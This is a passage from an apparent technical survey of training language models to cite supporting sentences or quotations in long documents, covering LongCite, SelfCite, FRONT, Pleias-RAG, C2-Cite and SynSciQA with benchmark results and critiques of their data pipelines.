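START's model chooses among a few 100-word documents, but many language models can now read a whole report or book at once. A citation to a text that long helps little unless it points to the relevant passage. In *LongCite*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained two small models to answer questions about texts of up to 128,000 tokens and to cite the sentences that support each statement. The team, from Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, used distillation, with Zhipu's larger model GLM-4 writing the training examples.

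### Thousands of sentences instead of five passages

A program numbers every sentence in the document, and the model cites by writing a number or a range, such as [6-8] for sentences 6 through 8. At roughly 37 tokens per sentence, a text of 128,000 tokens gives the model about 3,500 sentences to choose from, compared with five passages in most of the work described so far.

The model also has to decide where the evidence starts and stops. If the evidence is in sentences 732 and 733, a citation to 731 misses it, although a 100-word passage would probably have covered all three. A sentence may also depend on its neighbours. One that begins with "he" or "our method" can't support a claim about a particular person or method unless the reader also sees what came before.

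Longer inputs make this kind of task harder even for strong models. In *Ref-Long*, Wu, Gu and colleagues (2025) took documents of about 1,000 tokens each, hid sentences about a penguin counting stars in them, and asked models to list every document that mentioned a particular number of stars. On the hardest version, GPT-4o's list was exactly right in 85% of tasks with 8 documents but 19% with 24. On a sample of the 24-document tasks, two PhD students were right 92% of the time.

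### Measuring how narrow a citation is

Zhang and colleagues also built a benchmark, LongBench-Cite, from 1,000 existing questions in English and Chinese. They include questions about facts in one or several documents, requests for summaries of government reports, and the 50 varied requests from real users that make up the LongBench-Chat part.

GPT-4o does the scoring instead of TRUE, and the rules are more lenient than ALCE's. A statement gets a recall of 1 if its citations fully support it and 0.5 if they partially support it. An uncited statement also gets 1 if it only introduces or sums up other statements. A citation counts as precise if it supports at least one key point of its statement.

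Under these rules, a model could do very well by citing the entire document every time. The benchmark therefore also reports citation length, the average number of tokens in a citation. For an answer with citations $c_1, \dots, c_m$, each a single sentence or an unbroken run of sentences,

$$\text{citation length} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}|c_j|,$$

where $|c_j|$ is the number of tokens in citation $c_j$. If an answer cites two single sentences of 30 and 50 tokens and a run of 100 tokens, its citation length is 60. A lower number means that the reader has less text to search through for each citation. It doesn't show how many citations there are, so a statement that cites five scattered sentences of 40 tokens looks as concise as one that cites a single such sentence.

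### From a document to a training example

The pipeline that makes the data is called CoF ("coarse to fine") because it first finds the right region of the document and then the right sentences. For example, the document could be a 60,000-token history of the Eiffel Tower.

1. **Question and answer.** GLM-4 reads the document and proposes five questions, and a program picks one at random, say, how crews have protected the iron from rust. GLM-4 then answers from the full text without citing anything.
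2. **Retrieval.** The program cuts the document into 469 chunks of up to 128 tokens and uses each sentence of the answer as a search query. It aims for about 40 chunks in total, with at most ten per sentence. An answer of five sentences gets eight chunks for each.
3. **Chunk citations.** GLM-4 sees the question, the answer and all the retrieved chunks in document order. It divides the answer into statements and adds chunk numbers without changing the wording. The statement that crews repaint the tower about every seven years might get chunk 212.
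4. **Sentence citations.** A chunk can begin or end in the middle of a sentence, so the program joins chunk 212 to chunks 211 and 213 and numbers the complete sentences. GLM-4 picks those that support the statement, perhaps [6-7], or reports that there are none. The program converts the numbers to positions in the whole document, such as [732-733].
5. **Filtering.** The program discards the example if fewer than 20% of its statements have a citation.

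The questions vary because GLM-4 gets one of four instructions at random. These ask for general questions or for questions that require a summary, specific information or reasoning that combines several facts. GLM-4 answers before citing because most models answer worse when they have to do both at once.

The filter discards answers with very few citations, on the reasoning that they probably came from GLM-4's memory, but it doesn't check whether the citations are correct. An answer with five statements passes with one citation, even a wrong one. No entailment model or other separate checker judges the examples, so the only check on support comes in the fourth step, when GLM-4 can reject a chunk. Even then, GLM-4 only has to find sentences that support "some key points" of the statement, a weaker requirement than the full support that AGREE and START check for with TRUE.

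From 50,000 documents, including books, encyclopedia articles, academic papers and code, the pipeline produced 44,600 examples.

Before making this dataset, Zhang and colleagues tried CoF without the filter on the benchmark's questions and compared it with other ways of getting cited answers from GLM-4. The third column shows answer quality relative to GLM-4's answers without citations.

| Method | Citation F1 | Answer quality kept | Citation length |
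|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything, answer and cite together | 65.4 | 95% | 169 |
| Search with the question, answer and cite from the sentences found | 79.1 | 79% | 48 |
| Answer first, then search the full text for sentences to cite | 57.3 | 100% | 147 |
| Answer first, then cite from retrieved sentences | 62.8 | 100% | 48 |
| CoF | 65.8 | 100% | 89 |

CoF produces the best citations of the methods that do not change the answer. The second method has a much higher citation F1, but it answers from a handful of retrieved sentences, which are a poor basis for an answer about a whole document. On government reports, its summaries scored 29.0 for correctness, compared with 65.9 for summaries written from the full text.

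### Results for the two students

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the open base models Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B on the 44,600 examples plus 76,000 ordinary chatbot conversations. Each model took 18 hours to train on 32 GPUs. The resulting models, LongCite-8B and LongCite-9B, write the answer and its citations together without retrieval.

The last two columns give GPT-4o's grades for answer correctness. For the LongCite models, the final column is for versions trained on the same questions and answers with the citations removed.

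| Model | Citation F1 | Citation length | Correctness, with citations | Correctness, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCite-8B | 72.0 | 85 | 71.7 | 67.6 |
| LongCite-9B | 69.2 | 91 | 70.4 | 65.6 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 67.2 | 132 | 77.6 | 78.3 |
| GPT-4o | 65.6 | 220 | 69.4 | 78.2 |
| GLM-4 | 65.4 | 169 | 73.7 | 77.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 40.4 | 174 | 62.0 | 65.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 19.7 | 100 | 52.1 | 60.2 |

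Both student models cite better than the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and their citations are less than half as long. The F1 scores probably understate this lead, because longer citations are more likely to include something relevant. Zhang and colleagues say this is why GLM-4 beats both students on government reports, where its citations average 188 tokens and LongCite-9B's average 86.

As with Self-RAG and CaLF, the model that grades the citations had no part in making the training data.

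### Better answers as well as better citations?

Prompted models generally answered worse when they also had to cite, but the student models answered better. LongCite-8B's answers scored 4.1 points higher than those of the version trained without citations, and LongCite-9B's scored 4.8 points higher. These are average relative gains of 7% and 9%. The gains of 16% and 28% that the paper highlights are for government reports alone.

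In one example, someone asked whether Duke Energy and Affiliated Managers Group are both based in Massachusetts. The 9B model trained without citations attributed the second company's list of offices to Duke Energy as well. LongCite-9B cited a sentence that places Duke Energy's headquarters in North Carolina, and correctly answered that only Affiliated Managers Group is based in Massachusetts.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the versions without citations relied heavily on the beginning of a document when summarizing it. They suspect that the sentence numbers help LongCite keep track of which parts it has covered. In their example, LongCite-9B summarizes a report on purchasing programs at the US Department of Homeland Security, drawing on sentences from 89 to 261. Its summary is more detailed, but it states that 10 of 28 programs were on track and "the remaining 14" were not, which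 leaves four unaccounted for. The citation for this statement covers nine sentences, so a reader would need some time to find the mistake.

It is less clear whether the students answer better than an ordinary chat model. In *SelfCite*'s repeat of the test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 71.7 for correctness with citations, far above the 52.1 in the table, while LongCite-8B scored 69.6. The evidence that adding citations to this training data improves the answers is stronger than the evidence that the resulting model beats a standard one.

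### What matters in the training data

Three further models show which parts of the data matter. All are versions of the 9B model, tested on LongBench-Chat.

| Training data | Recall | Precision | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCite's examples | 57.6 | 78.1 | 63.6 |
| The same, without the filter | 57.4 | 71.2 | 61.2 |
| Citations from retrieved sentences instead of CoF | 50.6 | 57.2 | 50.1 |
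| Answers without citations, with one example in the prompt | 7.6 | 15.6 | 6.3 |

The filter's effect is small and uncertain. LongBench-Chat has only 50 questions, and scores move by a few points between runs. For example, LongCite-8B's score on government reports went from 78.5 in the original paper to 84.5 in SelfCite's rerun.

The third row is more surprising. When GLM-4 cited directly from retrieved sentences, its citations on LongBench-Chat scored 63.4, only slightly below CoF's 66.1. But a student trained on such citations scored 13.5 points lower than one trained on CoF's. Zhang and colleagues believe this is because sentence retrieval produces scattered numbers, such as [3][7][15], while CoF produces runs of neighbouring sentences, which are easier to learn. If so, the quality of the training citations doesn't reliably predict how well the student will cite.

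The skill may also be limited to the kind of task in the training data. Wu and colleagues tested LongCite-8B on listing the documents that contain a given piece of news. With 24 documents, it scored an F1 of 12.5, compared with 52.4 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They conclude that training on one long-document task may not help with another. But LongCite-8B started from the base version of Llama rather than the instruction-trained one, and it learned to answer in a particular format. Some of the gap may therefore come from trouble with unfamiliar instructions.

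### People prefer the students' citations

People judged the citations in 150 anonymized answers to the LongBench-Chat questions, 50 from GLM-4 and 50 from each of the two students. The table compares the resulting citation F1 with the automatic scores.

| Model | People | GPT-4o | TRUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCite-8B | 82.6 | 67.4 | 42.0 |
| LongCite-9B | 75.8 | 63.6 | 47.1 |
| GLM-4, prompted | 60.2 | 47.1 | 30.8 |

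Human raters ranked the three models in the same order as GPT-4o did, and their individual judgements matched GPT-4o's much more often than they matched TRUE's. The human scores are higher than GPT-4o's, partly because GPT-4o marks down cited sentences with unclear pronouns. The students lead GLM-4 by at least 15 points in the human ratings, so their lead is unlikely to be caused only by the automatic judge. But GLM-4 was answering and citing in one step here. Nobody rated CoF's output, so these ratings can't confirm that the students cite better than the pipeline that produced their training data.

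### How can students outscore their own training pipeline?

According to GPT-4o, they do. CoF has an average citation F1 of 65.8, below both LongCite-8B (72.0) and LongCite-9B (69.2). Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign that a model could keep improving on its own data. The separate scores give a more mixed picture:

| Questions | CoF | LongCite-8B | LongCite-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One document (MultiFieldQA) | 65.6 | 80.8 | 74.8 |
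| Several Wikipedia articles (HotpotQA) | 50.6 | 60.3 | 64.8 |
| Several Chinese search results (DuReader) | 67.4 | 73.1 | 74.4 |
| Varied requests (LongBench-Chat) | 66.1 | 67.4 | 63.6 |
| Government reports | 79.1 | 78.5 | 68.2 |

The students are clearly ahead on the first three datasets, but not on the last two.

One likely reason is that they cite different answers. CoF has to find support for whatever GLM-4 wrote, including anything GLM-4 added from memory, while the students write their own statements and may stick to what they can cite. GLM-4's answers also score higher on correctness, at 77.2 compared with the students' 71.7 and 70.4, so they may contain more that needs support. To test this, researchers could have CoF add citations to the students' answers and have the students cite GLM-4's.

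*A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes a similar experiment with IBM's Granite add-on, which was also trained on synthetic citations. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote answers for the English part of LongBench-Cite, and both it and the much smaller add-on cited sources for those answers. Averaged over the four datasets, Llama's citations scored about 42 and the add-on's about 69. Training can therefore improve citations a great deal even when the answer stays the same. But the experiment didn't include the pipeline that produced the add-on's training data, so it can't show whether a trained model can cite better than its own pipeline when both cite sources for the same answers.

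Retrieval could also limit CoF's score. The pipeline retrieves about 40 chunks, or roughly 5,000 tokens, and can't cite evidence outside them, while the students read the whole document. If this is the cause, CoF's score should rise when it retrieves more chunks, and the students should gain most on statements whose evidence the search missed. The table offers some evidence against this explanation, because the largest gap is on MultiFieldQA, where documents are shortest and 40 chunks would cover most of a typical text. But a two-sentence answer gets only 20 chunks, so retrieval could still hurt citations in short answers.

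The filter probably adds a little to the students' lead over CoF. It removed poorly cited examples from the training data, but CoF's score of 65.8 includes such answers. Without the filter, LongCite-9B scored 2.4 points lower on LongBench-Chat. If the loss were the same across the whole benchmark, it would account for most of the 9B model's lead over CoF but less than half of the 8B model's. Scoring CoF and the students only on questions where CoF's answer passes the filter would make the comparison fairer.

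Finally, CoF's random errors may cancel out in training, as those in WebGLM's data may have. Researchers could test this by adding random errors to some training citations and consistent errors to others, such as always leaving out the last sentence of a run. If so, the student should recover much better from the random errors than from the consistent ones. Averaging can't be the full explanation, because the student trained on citations from retrieved sentences scored 50.1 on LongBench-Chat, well below the 63.4 of the method that made its data.

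### SelfCite and newer results

LongCite learns from fixed examples, so it gets no feedback on the citations it writes itself. *SelfCite* adds this feedback with its test of whether a citation is sufficient and necessary. For a statement $r$, a document $C$ and cited sentences $E$, the reward is

$$\text{Reward}(E) = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E).$$

The first term is high when the cited sentences are sufficient to support the statement, and the second is low when they are necessary. If the log-probability of the statement about repainting is −12 with only the cited sentences and −30 with everything except them, the reward is 18. If the model had cited the wrong sentences, the figures might be −30 and −12, for a reward of −18. A correct citation can still get a low reward if the document repeats the fact elsewhere, because removing one mention then barely lowers the statement's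 probability.

SelfCite raised LongCite-8B's average citation F1 by up to 5.3 points, from a baseline of 73.8 in the team's own run. Sampling ten sets of citations for each statement and keeping the one with the highest reward gave 77.5. Preference training on 2,000 questions, with the selected citations as the better answers and the original ones as the worse, gave 77.9 without this sampling at answer time. Doing both gave 79.1. The average citation grew only from 84 to 95 tokens, so longer citations are unlikely to explain much of the gain.

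The selected citations tended to be slightly longer than the originals, so the model could learn during training to cite more text instead of better text. The team therefore added random nearby sentences to the worse citations until both versions covered the same number of sentences. Without this step, citation F1 on HotpotQA fell from 64.1 to 60.5 and citations grew to 153 tokens. With it, F1 rose to 71.5. Even with the correction, using 8,000 training questions instead of 2,000 lowered F1 to 64.4 and lengthened citations to 195 tokens.

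The team also tried training without GLM-4's citations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered LongCite's questions, and a program identified the sentences that mattered by removing random parts of the document and measuring the effect on the answer. Training on 11,000 of these examples gave an F1 of 65.7, and SelfCite raised it to 71.5, close to LongCite-8B's score. In the same study, Anthropic's citation service, running on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 81.3. Its lead over SelfCite came mainly from the Chinese search questions.

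More recent work questions whether models should cite single sentences. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prompted four models on the English part of LongBench-Cite and varied the size of the blocks they could cite from 1 to 32 sentences. To keep the comparison fair, they compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text. Single-sentence blocks never gave the best citation F1, and blocks of four to eight sentences usually did. For example, when Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct cited four to seven sentences in total, it scored 50.7 with single-sentence blocks and 68.7 with four-sentence blocks.

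Some of that difference comes from the scoring, since a block counts as relevant if any part of it is. Wang and colleagues point out that recall doesn't have this bias and still tends to peak at medium-sized blocks. This is good evidence that very large blocks hurt, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement over single sentences is real. They also tested only prompted models. LongCite's citations average about two sentences, and its training may have taught it to place citation boundaries more accurately than a prompted model can.

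Some uses need citations shorter than a sentence. *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tested models on citing only the necessary part of a sentence. LongCite-8B scored an F1 of 53.3, but it was at a disadvantage because it can only cite complete sentences. A 7-billion-parameter model trained for the task on 500 human-labelled and 1,000 additional examples scored 73.2.

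## FRONT and later systems: learning to quote and to cite parts of sentences

LongCite's models cite by sentence number, and a program looks up the text. A model can also copy the words it relies on, as GopherCite did after training on quotations that people had rated. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models*, by the team that later built START, describes FRONT, which uses synthetic data to teach models to do this. A FRONT model first lists quotations from the passages, each with its passage number, and then writes an answer from them. The quotations leave out most of the irrelevant text, and the numbers show which passages to cite.

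### Answers from ChatGPT, a filter trained on human labels

1. The pipeline starts with 11,725 questions that people had typed into Google. Of these, 7,725 need long answers and 4,000 need short ones.
2. A keyword search finds 100 web passages per question, and a language model trained for ranking picks the best five.
3. ChatGPT writes a cited answer, with instructions and a few worked examples in its prompt.
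4. ChatGPT removes uninformative answers. A second model, the discriminator, then rates how well the cited passages support each sentence, and a program drops answers with a low average.
5. ChatGPT extracts the words in each cited passage that support the sentence.

The discriminator is a Llama-2-7B model trained on 8,834 statements from AI search engines. Human annotators had checked each statement against its cited sources. Full support counts as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0, and an answer needs an average of at least 0.8 to pass. After both filters, 8,098 answers (69%) remained.

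A five-sentence answer can pass this filter even if one sentence is completely unsupported. Only 867 of the discriminator's training pairs are examples of no support, the worst kind of error, and the paper doesn't report the discriminator's accuracy. But because the discriminator learned from human labels, it is less likely to make the same mistakes as TRUE, which computes FRONT's citation scores.

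The filter runs before ChatGPT extracts the quotations, and no later step checks them. People who examined 50 of the examples found that 93% of the quotations came from the given passage. A simple text search could have caught most of the others.

### Quotations first, then preference pairs

The student models are the base versions of Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning trains them to write the quotations and then the answer. ChatGPT had produced the answer first and the quotations second, so, as in Self-RAG, the training text places evidence before the answer even though it was chosen afterwards.

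After this stage, the answers sometimes didn't match the quotations. The second stage therefore uses direct preference optimization, the method START uses for its pairs. Both texts in a pair begin with the same quotations $g$. The better one continues with ChatGPT's answer $y^+$, and the worse one with an answer $y^-$ from a prompted Llama-2-7B. For a question and passages $x$, the log-probability of either text splits into two parts:

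$$\log \pi(g, y \mid x) = \log \pi(g \mid x) + \log \pi(y \mid x, g).$$

The first part is the same in both texts, so it cancels out of the loss. Training on these pairs teaches the model to use its quotations better but gives it no direct signal about which quotations to pick.

Because the second answer comes from a weaker model, Huang and colleagues assume it is worse and don't use a checker to confirm this. The assumption is usually safe for citations, but the two answers also differ in style and content, and the student may learn those differences too.

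The table shows how each stage changed the 7B model. For QAMPARI, correctness is ALCE's measure of how complete the lists are.

| Model | ASQA citation F1 | ELI5 citation F1 | QAMPARI citation F1 | ASQA correctness | ELI5 correctness | QAMPARI correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, prompted | 17.6 | 4.5 | 6.2 | 24.3 | 4.5 | 12.6 |
| Fine-tuned without quotations | 65.6 | 41.2 | 21.4 | 40.3 | 9.6 | 12.9 |
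| Fine-tuned with quotations | 67.4 | 46.2 | 22.5 | 39.0 | 10.0 | 12.2 |
| With quotations and pairs (FRONT) | 73.6 | 56.9 | 24.8 | 40.8 | 9.2 | 11.5 |
| ChatGPT, prompted | 71.2 | 48.2 | 20.4 | 40.4 | 12.5 | 20.3 |

FRONT cites better than its teacher on all three datasets, although it gives fewer of the expected facts on ELI5 and QAMPARI. The quotations add surprisingly little, about 2 points of citation F1 on ASQA, 5 on ELI5 and 1 on QAMPARI, while the preference pairs add about 6, 11 and 2. Nobody tested the pairs without the quotations, so a model trained that way might do nearly as well.

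Quotations may still be useful to readers. People judged 94% of the 7B model's quotations authentic on ASQA, 92% on ELI5 and 86% on QAMPARI. They also rated how helpful the quotations were for the question, but did not check whether each one supported the sentence that relied on it.

### What a text search can check

A program can test whether a quotation is authentic by searching for it in the source. The test is exact and needs no entailment model, but it can't establish whether the quotation supports the claim.

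*SEVA* (2026), a paper on automatically checking attributions, gives an example of a claim that its source contradicts. The claim is that a study involved 500 participants from 12 countries, but the source reads, "The research included 500 volunteers from 8 different nations." If a model quoted that sentence as evidence, a text search would find the quotation in the source, but the claim would still be false.

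A careful reader would at least notice the wrong number, but other cases are harder to spot. In *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Chen, Li and colleagues discuss a passage about the Great Barrier Reef in which one sentence begins "Designated a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 1981, the reef faces threats". If a model cited this sentence for a claim about the reef off Belize, the quotation would be genuine, but a reader couldn't tell from it that the sentence is about a reef in Australia.

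*Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of clinical answers, separately scores whether every claim has a quotation, whether the quotation is copied accurately, and whether it is enough to support the claim. A text search can check only the accuracy of the copying.

Software can also prevent misquotation while the model writes. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of getting a model to follow every claim with a document number and a quotation, without fine-tuning. The first simply prompts the model. The second, constrained decoding, blocks every token that would make the quotation differ from the source. The third lets the model write freely, then replaces an inexact quotation with the most similar text in the cited document if enough words overlap. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B. The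 document score measures whether the model cited the right documents, and the quotation score measures whether it found the right words in them.

| Method | ASQA, document | ASQA, quotation | BioASQ (biomedical), document | BioASQ, quotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 33.9 | 12.8 | 58.1 | 6.2 |
| Constrained decoding | 74.6 | 55.1 | 43.4 | 17.4 |
| Replacement afterwards | 81.0 | 61.9 | 49.3 | 24.2 |

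In every row, the model is better at finding the right document than the right words, and the same holds for the other model, Gemma-3-12B. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, which compares each quotation with reference passages and so penalizes equally good quotations that differ from them. Enforcing exact quotations doesn't reliably improve quotation scores. Gemma's score on BioASQ fell from 28.8 with prompting to about 21 with either of the other methods.

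Replacement can even cause the kind of error in the example about the study. Suppose the model claims that the volunteers came from 12 countries and supports this with an invented quotation, "The research included 500 volunteers from 12 different nations." The invented and real sentences share eight of their ten distinct words, an overlap of 0.8. The required minimum is 0.7, so the program inserts the real sentence, which mentions 8 nations. The quotation is now authentic but contradicts the model's claim of 12 countries.

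### Pleias-RAG: quoting with 350 million parameters

In *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources*, Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) trained two models to quote, with 350 million and about a billion parameters. Models this small store few facts and depend heavily on their sources. They also run on very cheap hardware. Pleias, the French company that made the two models, reports that they serve as legal assistants on Raspberry Pi computers.

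Langlais and colleagues built a training set far larger than any other in this line of work, with 3.1 million examples and about 9.5 billion tokens. A program picked a random passage from a collection of openly licensed text, and a version of Google's Gemma 3 12B wrote a question that the passage could answer. A keyword search then added other passages. The larger Gemma 3 27B wrote reasoning and quoted answers for 4,000 of these questions, and the team removed all the invented quotations it found. The team then fine-tuned a 12B model on the cleaned examples and used it to write the answers for the whole set, because it cost less than the larger model and was easier to control. They filtered these answers too.

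In about 5% of the examples, the passages are unrelated to the question, so that the model learns to decline. This doesn't prepare it for passages that are on the right subject but lack the answer. When someone asked who the chess player Magnus Carlsen's wife is, and the passages didn't mention her, the model gave general biographical details about him instead, and every quotation in such an answer could be genuine.

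On 2WikiMultiHopQA, where questions require facts from more than one article, both models scored higher than all the others tested, which had up to 8 billion parameters. On HotpotQA, a similar set, they were comparable to models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The 350M model also gave at least partly correct answers to 407 of 864 questions that Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B had both got wrong, although choosing questions that the larger models failed favours the small one. Gemma 3 12B graded the answers, and a related model had written the training data.

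These benchmarks score only the final answer, so they don't show how often the quotations are exact or support the claims. FRONT's 7B model misquoted in 6% to 14% of cases, so it is worth using a text search to check the quotations from a model a twentieth of its size.

### Less than a sentence, and sometimes more

The sentence about the Great Barrier Reef goes on to list climate change, coral bleaching and pollution. A reader who wants to know when the reef became a World Heritage Site doesn't need the list but does need the reef's name, which the sentence omits. Chen and colleagues would cite only the opening words of the sentence and the earlier clause that names the reef.

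They labelled 800 examples to this standard. Half of them require several separate pieces of text, 35% require part of a sentence, and only 15% match an ordinary sentence citation. They then fine-tuned a Llama-3.1-8B model, which they call a credit model, on the labels and used it to filter further examples written by larger models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-3.5. The labelled examples all contain good citations, and the paper doesn't explain how the credit model learned to recognise bad ones.

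Training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score, which measures word overlap with human citations, from 46.2 to 73.2. The paper is inconsistent about which data produced this gain. It first credits a mix of human-labelled and machine-written examples, but a later comparison gives the same score for 500 human-labelled examples alone, and 76.5 when synthetic examples bring the total to 1,000. If the later account is right, the human-labelled examples raised the score by 27 points and the synthetic data added only 3.3, on a test set of probably about 160 examples.

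### Are finer citations better?

Wang and colleagues varied the size of the blocks that prompted models could cite and found that the smallest blocks usually did not produce the best citations. Answer correctness hardly changed with block size. The study also suggests that small blocks hurt large models most. The table shows how much citation F1 improved when each model moved from the smallest blocks to its best block size. The smallest blocks had one sentence in the first two rows, two in the third and four in the last.

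| Sentences cited per statement | Llama 8B | GPT-OSS 20B | Llama 70B | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–7 | 22% | 29% | 35% | 48% |
| 8–15 | 67% | 52% | 79% | 52% |
| 16–31 | 2% | 34% | 70% | 97% |
| 32–63 | 42% | 39% | 39% | 5% |

The gains grow steadily with model size in the first and third rows, follow no clear pattern in the second, and nearly vanish for the largest model in the fourth. Wang and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at combining information across sentences and that small blocks hinder this.

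Another explanation is that the rows compare different statements. With single-sentence blocks, a statement backed by one well-chosen sentence doesn't appear in the table. A statement gets into the first row only if the model cited at least four sentences for it, which may mean that it was hard to support. With four-sentence blocks, one citation is enough to get a statement into that row. For Llama 70B, the first row compares 379 statements with 1,037 others.

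Another test in the same study avoids this selection. Wang and colleagues chose the best block size for each type of task on half of the questions, then tested it on the other half without restricting how much text a statement cited. F1 was higher than with single sentences by 23% for the 8B model, 24% for the 20B, 30% for the 70B and 16% for the 120B. Larger blocks still did better, but their advantage no longer grew with model size. This test has the opposite weakness, because larger blocks also let a model cite more text.

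Single sentences aren't necessarily easier for readers either. Where models cited 8 to 15 sentences one at a time, they gave about nine per statement, and only 30% to 39% were relevant. The study didn't time anyone checking citations, so the benefit to readers is unmeasured. Training may also make models better at citing small units. A 7B model learned to cite parts of sentences for short answers from a single context, but there is no comparable test for long answers or larger models.

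### C2-Cite: giving the citation symbol a meaning

*C2-Cite* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) returns to citing whole passages and changes how the model represents a citation. To a language model, [2] is an arbitrary symbol that refers to a different text in every question. C2-Cite replaces it with a single token. That token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, is the average of the embeddings of all the tokens in passage 2.

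As the model writes, a small classifier decides at each step whether a word or a citation comes next. For a citation, the model converts its current internal state $h$ into a vector $z = Wh + b$ and compares it with the average embeddings $c_1, \dots, c_N$ of the passages. The probability of citing passage $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(c_i \cdot z)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(c_j \cdot z)}.$$

Training also encourages later words to pay attention to earlier citations, so that a source can influence the next sentence.

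An average ignores word order. If two passages contain the same words but swap the producer and the drummer, as in the earlier example, their embeddings $c_i$ are identical and they get the same probability. The model still reads the full passages and can use their word order in the answer, but this last step can't distinguish the two passages. The method therefore seems better suited to finding a passage on the right subject than to checking exactly what it says.

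Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on SynSciQA, a synthetic dataset with three versions of increasing quality. With the best version, C2-Cite reached a citation F1 of 75.3 on ASQA, compared with 47.1 for ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. Without the averaged embeddings, it scored 48.8, so the embeddings account for nearly all of the gain. However, the fine-tuning baseline is weak, since simply prompting Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave 57.9.

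FRONT is a stronger baseline. When Yu and colleagues ran it on Llama-3-8B, it scored 72.0 on ASQA and 51.2 on ELI5, against 75.3 and 54.8 for C2-Cite. But FRONT originally scored 73.6 and 56.9 with the older Llama-2-7B, which narrows C2-Cite's lead on ASQA and puts FRONT ahead on ELI5. C2-Cite has a clearer advantage in speed, partly because it doesn't write out quotations before answering.

The study also found that answers were less correct after ordinary fine-tuning on SynSciQA with citations than without them, the opposite of LongCite's result. Yu and colleagues think the meaningless citation symbols distracted the model from the content. The training method mattered more than the quality of the data. Even when trained on the lowest-quality version of SynSciQA, C2-Cite scored 68.8 on ASQA, well above ordinary fine-tuning on the highest-quality version.

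## SynSciQA and SynQA: building examples around known evidence

Most methods so far start with an answer and then have a checker decide whether the sources support it. Part of that check is unnecessary if the location of the evidence is already known. SynSciQA, the dataset behind C2-Cite, records which sources a model wrote for each question. SynQA mostly picks the supporting sentences before the question is written.

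### SynSciQA: sources written for a question

Schimanski, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Faithful and Robust LLM Specialists for Evidence-Based Question-Answering*, built SynSciQA in five steps:

1. GPT-4 lists more than 100 scientific topics, from corporate finance to dark matter.
2. GPT-4 writes 25 questions on each topic.
3. For each question, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 writes three paragraphs in the style of a book or research article. Each covers part of the answer and ends with an author, year and page number, which the model may make up.
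4. A program combines up to three of these paragraphs with three to six paragraphs from other topics.
5. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 answers the question from this mixture. Each sentence must cite exactly one source. If no source is relevant, the model must admit that it can't answer.

As with START's invented documents, some of these paragraphs may be false.

The steps produced 2,143 training examples, and two filters cut them down. The first needs no checker, because the program knows which paragraphs belong to the question. With $S_{\text{rel}}$ for those paragraphs, $S_{\text{irr}}$ for the others and $C$ for all the sources that an answer cites, the answer passes if

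$$(C \neq \emptyset \ \text{and}\ C \cap S_{\text{irr}} = \emptyset)\quad\text{or}\quad(C = \emptyset\ \text{and}\ S_{\text{rel}} = \emptyset).$$

The second filter checks each sentence separately. The sentence must have a correctly formatted citation, and two entailment models must both classify it as supported by the cited source. In an invented example, the question is why the Eiffel Tower is taller in summer. Source 1 explains that iron expands when it warms, source 2 gives the growth as about 15 centimetres, and sources 3 to 5 are about other topics.

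| Answer | First filter | Second filter |
|---|---|---|
| Iron expands when it warms [1]. The tower grows by about 15 cm [2]. | Pass | Pass |
| Iron expands when it warms [2]. The tower grows by about 15 cm [1]. | Pass | Fail |
| Iron expands when it warms [1]. The tower grows by about 15 cm. | Pass | Fail |
| Iron expands when it warms [1]. The tower grows by about 15 cm [5]. | Fail | – |
| None of the sources answers the question. | Fail | – |

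The first filter left 1,386 examples and the second left 669, or 31% of the original set. More than a third of the answers therefore cited a paragraph from another topic, or failed to cite anything when they should have. Some of these may have been good answers, because "irrelevant" only means that the paragraph came from another topic, and topics in the same science can overlap.

Four researchers checked 300 sentences from the final set against their sources, with two judging each sentence. Both judges found the sentence supported in 94.3% of cases and unsupported in 2.0%, and they disagreed on the rest. The errors were subtle. For example, one source divides the main digestive organs into the tract, which runs from the mouth to the large intestine, and accessory organs such as the liver, but the answer left out the accessory organs when it listed the main ones. Nobody checked the rejected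 answers, so the number of good examples the filters discarded is unknown.

### From invented science to real reports

Schimanski and colleagues tested models on four sets of questions, three of which use real sources. The main score, attributability, is the share of an answer's sentences that would pass the second filter. The table gives this score for models without fine-tuning.

| Test set | Questions and sources | Zephyr-7B | Llama-2-13B-chat | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
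|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynSciQA (539) | Synthetic, on topics not in the training set | 13.0 | 25.0 | 64.9 | 86.3 |
| GenSearch (106) | Questions put to AI search engines, with web text | 5.3 | 9.7 | 54.7 | 60.3 |
| ChatReport (110) | Sustainability questions about companies, with passages from their reports | 5.2 | 10.5 | 46.7 | 61.2 |
| ClimateQA (261) | Climate questions, with passages from international scientific assessments | 2.3 | 2.1 | 18.9 | 28.0 |

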